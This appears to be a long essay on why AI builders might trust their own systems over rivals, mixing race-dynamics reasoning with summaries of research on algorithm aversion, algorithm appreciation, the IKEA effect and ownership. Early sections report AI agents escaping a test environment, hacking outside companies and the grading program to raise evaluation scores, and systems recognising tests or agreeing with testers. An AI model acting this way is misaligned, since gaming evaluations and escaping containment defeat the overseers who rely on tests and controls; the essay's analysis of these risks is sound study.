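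A builder's trust in itself can strengthen its incentive to deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hurt every player equally doesn't affect the choice between waiting and deploying, so only the rewards of being first matter. A player who thinks its own AI is safer has a further reason to go first, because doing so seems to save everyone from a worse system. The paper calls this the "Saviour's Trap". If both players think this way, each will rush to deploy before the other.

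### Shared flaws

A builder that estimates a 10% chance of failure for its own AI and 15% for a rival's needs a reason for the difference. Companies build their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on an evaluation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thought every leading AI company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

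Shared flaws make the rival's AI more dangerous too, so they don't necessarily defeat the case for building. If the true chance of failure is 25% for the builder's AI and 30% for the rival's, the total risk from the rival is 44%. Building is then safer than pausing unless the chance that the rival will also pause exceeds about 43%, up from 22% when the builder had misjudged only its own system. But as the shared danger grows, the rival's character matters less, since nobody can misuse an AI that has already escaped control. If both systems have a 60% chance of failing, the threshold drops to about 12%, so the builder should pause even if there is only a fairly small chance that the rival will do the same.

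### Tests that dangerous systems pass

The argument from inspection depends on how often a dangerous AI would pass the tests. In the earlier calculation, this was 26%, so passing reduced the risk from 30% to 10%. If a dangerous AI would actually pass 78% of the time, passing reduces the risk only to 25%. The two estimates in the worked example are also 10% and 25%, so a builder could make the whole mistake just by overrating its tests.

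A system might behave well in a test because the test gives it no reason to misbehave, or because it recognises the test. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that was grading them, so a good score might have reflected only their skill at getting scores. Retraining a system until it passes also weakens the evidence, because the training may have fixed the flaw or only taught the system to pass. Using many copies of a model doesn't remove the risk either, since a thousand copies can share one bad tendency. Amodei describes the OpenAI agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group.

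A defender can reply that imperfect tests are better than none. A 25% risk is lower than 30%, and the builder can keep monitoring the system after release, give it power gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This is a good reply for systems that people can withdraw. For a superintelligence that could prevent its own shutdown, the builder would have to rely on tests of weaker systems, or on tests that the AI might recognize as tests.

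### What restrains human rivals

A rival company's leader is constrained by the law and by the need for customers, investors, chip suppliers and skilled staff who can quit or go to the press. Countries also depend on each other. Amodei's January plan to slow authoritarian states by denying them chips would work only because they need foreign technology. If constraints like these reduce the rival's chance of misusing a working AI from 20% to 5%, the rival's total risk falls from 32% to about 19%, and the builder's threshold falls from 69% to 48%. The builder's original estimate of 20% may well have been too high, since people tend to underestimate how honest others are.

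Rivals are also becoming easier to inspect. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If the auditors get real access, each company will have better evidence about the others than public statements and rumour. But Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so in his model it would not slow the race.

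Law is a weaker restraint between countries, and it can also hinder a pause. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such calls. Within the United States, a lawsuit accuses four AI companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption to slow down together, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". A builder might correctly expect a rival to keep racing even if the rival is honest and would rather stop.

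### Distrust that causes the race

If racing makes sense only when the other side races, expecting a rival to race can lead it to do so. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and start an arms race that neither wanted. The essay argues that by emphasising hostility toward China, he makes the danger he fears more likely. A similar process can weaken companies' promises. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment partly because of what rivals might do, and in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than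 to maintain commitments it won't follow.

Trusting a rival who really is racing could be disastrous, and hoping won't make a rival trustworthy. But a builder can make cooperation easier to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not competitors did the same, and called on democratic companies to agree limits on unchecked progress. This was a large change from January, when he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown.

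These statements are weak evidence that American rivals would pause if others did, because endorsing a slowdown is easy until somebody has to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei said that even under his own proposal, the democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators avoids part of this problem, since the company can let them in without slowing down first, and rivals can learn something from what they find.

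## When do people take a machine's judgement over a person's?

In experiments, people often give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to identical advice from a person, but many abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, even if a person makes bigger ones. These results don't support a simple tendency to trust machines more than people, which might otherwise have helped explain why builders would trust AI over rivals.

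### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money by betting on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read the application details of real past students and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a model that made the same forecasts from the same details.

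Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's results instead, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average, did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. This is *algorithm aversion*, a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does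 at least as well.

The effect persisted through several changes to the experiment. In the second study, 206 people all saw both sets of results, and they showed the aversion under three payment rules. The third study and its larger repeat, with 410 and 1,036 people online, used a task on which the model had a much bigger lead. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, earning $1 for an exact answer and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Their average error was 90–97% larger than the model's, compared with 15–29% for the student forecasts, yet seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it. In the last study, seeing the model perform had the same effect on 354 people who chose between the model and a stranger from the first experiment, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 741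 people saw both the model and the human perform before choosing, and 610 of them saw the model do better.

Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. In the first study, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, but this difference was not statistically significant.

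Some of this is ordinary disappointment. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it actually got about six. People who had seen it perform expected about 15. Their estimates of their own performance were also about half the control group's, at eight states rather than about 17, when the true figure was about two. Participants seem to have learned about as much from their own errors as from the model's, at least on this measure. Less reasonably, seeing the model's mistakes put some people off using it even though they still considered it better than themselves. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

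People may judge machines more harshly because they expect humans to improve. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Custom also seems to matter. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) studied how 1,199 people reacted to identical mistakes by humans and algorithms. It used information about who usually makes a decision to counter the harsher view of algorithms. This bias might be weaker at an AI company, where handing work to AI is normal.

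*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined how people react when a human expert fails. Among 219 participants who judged experts working with AI support, failure lowered trust in the expert on all three measures but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The study did not test whether the two effects differed from each other, but it suggests that people may blame the person rather than the machine when a person is in charge. An engineer whose AI agent fails could likewise blame a colleague's instructions.

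### Preferring the algorithm before seeing it fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference in six experiments, five of them with ordinary participants alone. In most of them, participants made an estimate, received advice, and then could revise the estimate. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

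weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and then receive advice that he weighs 163. If you change your guess to 152, you have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 45%. If you change it only to 149, the weight of advice is 30%. In the first experiment, the average was 45% when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Everyone received the same number, which was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either source. Giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm is called *algorithm appreciation*.

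Logg and colleagues found it even in matters of taste and romance:

| Task | Participants | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| Guess a person's weight (repeat) | 102 | 50% | 35% |

In the repeat, a further 52 people could choose their adviser, and 39 of them chose the algorithm over another participant.

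People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus, before they had seen anyone's performance. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while in the other only 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, so the gap arose because people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's.

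Expertise reduced the preference further. The researchers compared 301 online participants with 70 American national security professionals, who forecast more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the chances of three events, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by a set date. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals largely ignored advice from either source. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm.

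Logg and colleagues showed 119 other researchers the materials from the romance experiment and asked them to predict the results, with more accurate predictions earning a better chance of a $100 bonus. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice. Participants had actually given it about 11 points less. Senior researchers were no more accurate than graduate students.

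People can show algorithm appreciation and still give algorithms too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 24%, but should have given it about 50%, since averaging two people's guesses usually improves accuracy. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 34%, but this was further below the ideal, which was nearly 100%.

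### How the two findings fit together

The experiments mostly measured trust at different moments. Logg and colleagues asked people to rely on an algorithm before they had seen how well it performed, while Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion after people had seen it perform. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human. In the larger airline study, for example, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.92. People seem to expect an algorithm to do well and then lose confidence in it when they see it make mistakes.

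People's willingness to trust a model also depends on which human it is compared with. In four of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, the same comparison that weakened the preference for algorithms in 2019. When the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, participants were more willing to bet on the model, though seeing it make mistakes still made them less willing.

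In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies of 82,078 people. They argue that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and the task doesn't require a personal approach. People showed a modest preference for AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). If responses follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than one to the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

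MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, but resist it for others, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses. A patient may accept that an AI is accurate on average and still doubt that it can understand their own case.

The framework helps explain why studies disagree, but it leaves much unexplained. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, separate coders judged how capable AI seemed at each task and how personal the task was, so the analysis links average preferences to types of task but can't establish why any particular participant preferred the AI. Results also vary widely within each type. The review's supplement divides tasks at the median ratings. In the group most favourable to AI, the average effect is 0.20, but the 80% prediction interval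 runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study of that kind could easily find aversion.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI overall (d = −0.21). The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business, smaller in more realistic studies, and close to zero in the most recent years. The two reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to AI with a body, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The reviews probably share many underlying studies, so even where they agree, they don't independently confirm each other.

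A third review, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), gives more detail on AI that acts on its own. It analysed 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and again found a small preference for humans (d = −0.15). Acceptance was 0.34 lower when AI carried out decisions than when it only gave advice, and 0.20 lower when the task involved moral judgement. It was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human. If these estimates are added together, an AI seen as highly capable that made moral decisions by itself would be slightly less acceptable (by about 0.06) than one seen as less capable that only gave advice on non-moral matters.

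That sum is only a rough guide, because 21 of the 287 effect sizes involved AI that people saw as more capable, and only seven came from real-world settings. Acceptance also rose by about 0.02 a year, a rate that would erase the average aversion in seven or eight years if it continued.

### Newer results on chatbots and agents

Most of the older experiments gave people advice as a number or a short text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that conversation could improve people's calibration by giving them more evidence of an adviser's competence, or worsen it by exposing them to rhetoric and appeals to authority.

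In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision live with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more rational (d = 0.98) than the human advisers. But donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

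Participants may have trusted the chatbot partly because it wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 from the human advisers, and gave reasons much more often. An analysis of the conversations also found that 87% of the chatbots affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the humans, and participants saw more agreeable advisers of both kinds as less manipulative. A builder could also mistake agreement for trustworthiness if its system learns to agree with the people who test it.

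The unchanged donations are only weak evidence that trust in the chatbot had no effect on behaviour. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbots' average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so following either would have led to much the same donation. The same model gave everything to charity in all 20 trials when it was asked directly how to divide the money, without a conversation, but in conversation it moved a long way towards the views of the people it was advising.

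When AI does the whole job, people still seem to prefer humans. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about handing over tasks such as booking travel and managing money. Average trust was 3.02 out of 5 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and AI working together. Trust in the agent ranged from 2.49 for mental health and emotional support to 3.33 for learning. Only 15% of answers favoured handing over an entire task, and some participants wanted the agent to do most of the work but leave final approval to them.

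In a survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it to AI than people who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and other differences. Experience might make people comfortable with AI's faults, or people who dislike using AI for a task might not try it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and its scenarios were hypothetical.

### Do these findings apply to builders?

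Nobody in these experiments had built the AI they were judging, and Dietvorst and colleagues say they did not test the effect of helping to construct an algorithm. Experts are probably a closer match to builders than the general public is, but the national security professionals were experts in the subject of the forecasts, not in the algorithm. The other evidence is mixed. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave algorithmic advice more weight. In their experiment with professionals, those who said they knew more about algorithms took less advice from people and algorithms alike. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), belief in an AI's accuracy strongly predicted delegation, while knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. That suggests technical knowledge doesn't change reliance by itself, though few participants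 in such studies know as much as the people who train frontier models.

Builders also judge a system they made themselves. In the experiments, people's confidence in their own judgement made the algorithm less appealing. But builders who see an AI as an expression of their own skill may extend that confidence to the AI. Preferring their own judgement would then increase their trust in the machine, so the effect found in ordinary users could be reversed in builders.

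The humans in these studies were also unlike rivals. They were mostly other participants or hypothetical workers, with no reason to harm the person they advised. A rival may have such a reason, but only a few experiments have compared machines with people from another group that participants distrust. If people prefer an algorithm to a harmless stranger, a builder might prefer it to a rival even more strongly. But that extra preference would come from distrust of the rival, which these experiments barely measure.

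Most of the forecasting experiments concern ability, one of the three beliefs behind trust in Mayer and colleagues' account. Participants judge who will estimate more accurately, and a mistake costs them a few dollars at most. Harari's leaders fear what a ruthless competitor would do with power, and they need to know what their own AI would do with it. Someone could accept an algorithm's forecast of airline traffic every time and still refuse to let the algorithm run an airline. The review by Li and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether people would trust AI with power. It found that people are less accepting of AI that acts alone or makes moral decisions, which counts against a general willingness to hand machines power.

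A builder's position might make them more willing to accept an AI's judgement. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees ranking job applications as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants find it very personal. A builder who imagines an AI running an economy is in the recruiter's position, while for the people living in that economy, the AI's decisions would be about their own jobs and homes. By Qin and colleagues' account, the builder should therefore find an AI-run economy more appealing than those people do.

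### Watching a system fail every day

Builders see their systems make far more mistakes than any participant in these experiments saw an algorithm make. If algorithm aversion applies to them, they should lose confidence in their models faster than in colleagues who make the same errors. Engineers who read failure logs all day should trust the models less than executives who mostly see finished products. Builders should also tend to overrate a rival's AI, because they see its successes and few of its failures. The employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt their strongest models fit the prediction that builders lose confidence in their own systems, though they worry about deception and loss of control as well as ordinary errors.

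However, the same failures can raise trust if a builder expected worse. Suppose an engineer expects a new agent to fail on 40% of tasks and a customer expects it to fail on 5%. If it fails on 20%, the engineer will be pleased and the customer disappointed. Builders can also repair their systems, whereas the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments never improved. People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it. Agents' success rates at OpenAI rose sharply between March and October, so a researcher there could reasonably have trusted them more each month, even while watching them fail every day.

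Qin and colleagues' framework predicts a more selective response, in which repeated failures reduce a builder's preference for AI on a task only if they make people look more capable than the AI at it. Builders would then trust their agents to monitor training runs, which OpenAI's agents usually did successfully, but keep people writing the code that serves models to users, a task the agents usually failed. That would be sensible, but success at monitoring training runs is little evidence about how an AI would use power.

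Logg and colleagues' results apply most directly to systems that nobody has yet seen perform, such as superintelligent AI. People who think about superintelligent AI are in much the same position as the control group in the airline study, who expected the model to get five times as many exact answers as it could. An engineer might therefore distrust this week's model, having watched it fail, and still trust its superintelligent successor. Daily failures would correct the engineer's view of the successor only if the engineer took them as evidence about it, and it is easy to assume that someone will have fixed those failures by then.

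## Do people overrate the systems they build?

People tend to value things they made more than identical things somebody else made. When makers test their own tools, they also tend to report better results than outsiders do. Either tendency could give AI builders too much confidence in their systems, but most of the evidence comes from studies of storage boxes, toys and checklists for predicting violence.

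*Creator bias* is a maker's tendency to judge its own product more favourably than others judge it. Even a small bias could change whether a builder pauses. In the earlier example, a builder that put its own AI's risk of failure at 10% would pause only if it thought the rival was more than 69% likely to pause too. If creator bias had led the builder to estimate 10% when the true risk was 15%, the threshold should have been 53%. A builder that thought the rival was 60% likely to pause would then go ahead when it should have paused.

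### Boxes, origami and Lego

*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) named one form of creator bias after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In the first experiment, some of the 52 students assembled a plain black IKEA storage box, while others inspected one that was already assembled. Everyone then bid on the box. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Honest bidding is the best strategy under this rule, because a bid affects whether you buy but not what you pay.

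Students who had assembled their box bid $0.78 for it on average, compared with $0.48 from the others (d ≈ 0.6). They also liked it more, rating it 3.8 out of 7 rather than 2.5. Nobody could customise the box, so the builders weren't bidding more because they had tailored it to their tastes.

A higher bid isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who assembled a box may have learned that it is sturdy. Norton and colleagues' origami experiment is better evidence of misjudgement. Volunteers in a student centre folded a paper crane or frog and bid up to $1 to keep it. Other people bid on the same pieces without knowing who had made them, and another group bid on cranes and frogs folded by two experienced folders. On average, makers bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents for it and 27 cents for the experienced folders' work. The beginners therefore valued their own origami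 nearly as highly as other people valued the experts'.

The makers also seemed unaware that their opinion was unusual. When 14 more students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents on average and guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents. The sample is tiny, but if the result holds more widely, makers can't remove the bias just by imagining how a stranger would see their work.

In a third experiment, 118 students took part in pairs. The two students in each pair had different small Lego sets and bid against each other for both. Students who had built their own set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Students who had received a set already assembled bid 32 cents and 26 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a builder's own AI with a rival's, but the students had no reason to fear their partner's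 set.

The extra value appeared only when people finished the job. Lego builders who took their set apart before bidding did not value it significantly more than their partner's. In a final experiment, 39 students worked on a storage box, but the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, while the others bid $0.59, even though they had all the parts and could have completed the box with little effort.

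AI companies release finished models while the work of making AI safe is still incomplete, so the IKEA effect might make engineers fond of a model that works well without making them much more confident that it is safe. The effect also can't apply directly to superintelligent AI, because nobody has built any. If builders overrate a future system, they must be extending their opinion of earlier models to it or overrating their own ability.

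### Why making something raises its value

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the IKEA effect. People may overvalue what they make because they put effort into it, because they see it as proof of their competence, or because it feels like theirs. If effort causes the bias, people who spent years on a model should overrate it most. If a feeling of ownership is enough, a manager who wrote none of the code could overrate it too.

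Effort alone doesn't explain Norton and colleagues' results. Students who built their Lego and then took it apart did more work and handled the pieces for longer than students who only built theirs, yet they bid less.

Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, tested the explanations on children at a science museum. They first showed that five- and six-year-olds have the bias. After building a foam monster, these children raised their rating of it by 0.82 points on a five-point scale of happy and unhappy faces, compared with 0.36 points for an identical monster that the experimenter had built. Drawing a monster or using one as a counter in a board game had no such effect. Children aged three and four showed no clear preference for their own work.

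To test whether effort mattered, the researchers had 128 children either build a monster from ten loose pieces or add the last five to a half-finished one. The children then showed how much they valued the toys by dividing ten gold coins between pairs of them. Those who had done more of the building did not value their monster more. This is a fairly weak test, because adding five extra pieces to a foam monster is not much work and is probably fun.

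To test whether ownership mattered, the researchers told another 64 children that they couldn't keep their monsters and would have to leave them on the museum wall. These children still raised the value of their own monster by 0.92 coins, while their valuation of the identical one hardly changed. The effect clearly didn't require a chance to take the toy home. The result also counts somewhat against the competence explanation, since a public display should have made the monster better for showing off the child's skill. But the researchers removed ownership and added the display at the same time, so the two changes could have cancelled each other out. Marsh and colleagues also cite research in which feelings of competence helped explain how much adults would pay for things they had made.

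One possible explanation is that people treat what they make as an extension of themselves. This is close to *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. If so, an engineer who helped build an AI model could overrate it without owning shares in the company.

Large teams build AI models, so the bias might be weaker there if it depends on how much each person contributes. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* (Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser, 2022) tested this with 128 children in Britain and India. Half the pairs built one toy monster together, and in the other half each child built their own. Afterwards, the children valued a monster they had built about one coin more than before, and an identical one they hadn't built slightly less. The effect did not differ significantly between shared and individual work, or between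 the two countries. But each child in a pair still made half the toy, whereas someone at an AI company may contribute a tiny part of a model, so the study can't show whether the bias persists in much larger teams.

### Being able to change an algorithm

Most people who use an algorithm have no part in making it, but some can adjust its output. This small amount of control makes them much more willing to rely on it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast how well 20 real high school students had done on a maths test, and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. Participants could use a statistical model built by experts, and knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

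Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could change only ten of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount.

The amount of control made surprisingly little difference. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 68% among people who could adjust forecasts by two percentiles, and 71% among those who could adjust them by five or ten. The model was usually wrong by far more than two percentiles, so the smallest adjustment could correct little of its error.

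Control also seemed to improve people's opinion of the model. In a third experiment, 818 people took part in two rounds of forecasting. Among those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't adjust it. Those who could adjust it also rated its performance more highly relative to their own. But part of the difference may be because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback on their own mistakes.

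These participants were not overrating the model, since its forecasts were better than their own unaided ones. In the first two experiments, people who could make small adjustments to the model earned more because more of them used it. Control helped because people had been relying on the model too little. An AI builder who already relies heavily on a model may rely on it too much, and being able to adjust it could make that worse. Retraining a model might reassure its builder even if the retraining fixes only a small part of what could go wrong.

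Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting participants adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing a human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People are apparently more willing to rely on an imperfect adviser they can correct, whether human or algorithm. A builder can correct its own AI but not the head of a rival company, so this tendency could widen the gap in trust between the two even if the builder has no general preference for machines.

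### When colleagues build the algorithm

Many people at an AI company did not train its models but work alongside those who did. A field experiment at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, suggests that they may trust a system partly because their colleagues made it. Tapestry's staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that drew on 16 weeks of sales, as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

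Staff accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't understand. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, held 31 interviews with 14 employees after the experiment, including ten who made these decisions and two who had developed the algorithms. When the simpler, interpretable model recommended something surprising, staff made up stories about why it had gone wrong and overruled it. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that this led to more empty shelves and lower sales when the two models performed about equally well.

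Staff couldn't question the opaque model in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues think this combination made staff more willing to accept the model's advice. The evidence about the role of colleagues comes from interviews, because the study had no comparison group using an opaque model that strangers had built. Staff might also have preferred the opaque model because it used more information, which would be reasonable.

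If the explanation is right, it applies well to AI companies. Frontier models are opaque even to the people who train them, and most employees know and respect some of those people. Someone in sales or policy may have no good way to question a claim that a model is safe, and may accept it because a colleague they admire worked on the tests. But doubt can spread between colleagues in the same way, as it seems to have among the employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who think their strongest models are too dangerous to release.

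### Making an AI one's own

People can also feel that an AI is theirs without building much of it. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. For 240 of them, a language model wrote a small app to help. Everyone answered the same questions about their interests and motivation, but the researchers gave the model the answers from only half of the 240. They also let half of the 240 request up to three revisions in plain English.

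Among people who couldn't revise their app, those who received a tailored one felt more strongly that it was theirs, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale (d = 0.42). They had done no more work than the others, so the tailoring itself apparently raised their sense of ownership. The option to revise made no detectable difference. People who made more revisions reported less ownership, though they may have revised more because they already disliked the app.

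The ownership result is only suggestive. Ahmed and colleagues had not planned it as a main test, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They compared three kinds of app with the basic one on eleven outcomes, and chance alone would produce one or two apparently significant results among those 33 comparisons. People who received both tailoring and revisions showed no clear gain in ownership. The researchers also cite an earlier study of AI-written text that found nearly the opposite. In that study, people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the system only personalised it.

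Revising may have had so little effect because it gave people little real control. Each request made the model rewrite the whole app from the original plan, without using the current version, so a user who asked for one change could get others too. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had less freedom, but each adjustment did exactly what they wanted. Engineers who retrain a large model are in between, since they can change its behaviour a great deal but can't always predict what else will change.

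Ownership could also affect how people respond to failure. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership and forgave its failures more readily. This is the reverse of algorithm aversion. If the finding holds for AI builders, watching their models fail every day may reduce their trust less than the experiments on ordinary users suggest.

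Skjuve and colleagues surveyed 169 people who had customised chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some wanted the chatbot to be more reliable and trustworthy, and some wanted it to be an extension of themselves. The researchers warn that customising can give people an illusion of control over a system that a company controls. Builders have much more control than these users, but they can still overestimate how much they have.

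Heavy use of AI might weaken builders' sense of ownership. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. People felt ownership when they led the work and understood the result, but not when they only approved the AI's suggestions. One person said of some AI-written code, "I wouldn't consider this my work at all". Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so some engineers there may feel the same about parts of the next model. Others may still feel a project is theirs because they chose its direction. People in the survey sometimes felt strong ownership of things they couldn't have made without AI, such as the illustrations for a children's book. The survey was informal, though, with 52 complete responses, mostly from well-educated people who used AI heavily.

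None of these feelings is the same as trust. Norton and colleagues measured liking and what people would pay, Ahmed and colleagues measured ownership and satisfaction, and Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured reliance. An engineer might be proud of a model, think of it as hers and use it all day, but still insist on reading every command before it runs. Her sense of ownership could make her more careful, because a failure would embarrass her. The closest evidence of trust is that people who can adjust a model think it is more accurate, but that is a belief about the model's ability, not about how an AI would use power.

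### Do makers' tests come out better?

Builders also test their AI, and good tests could correct bias from fondness or pride. But builders design and run many of those tests themselves. Research on violence-prediction tools gives some idea of how much this can matter.

Psychologists and prison staff use risk assessment tools to judge how likely someone is to offend. Designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, so they benefit if their tool appears accurate. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) looked for an *authorship effect*, in which studies run by a tool's designers report better results than studies run by outsiders. They collected results for nine common tools from 83 studies of 30,165 people, about 31% of whom went on to offend.

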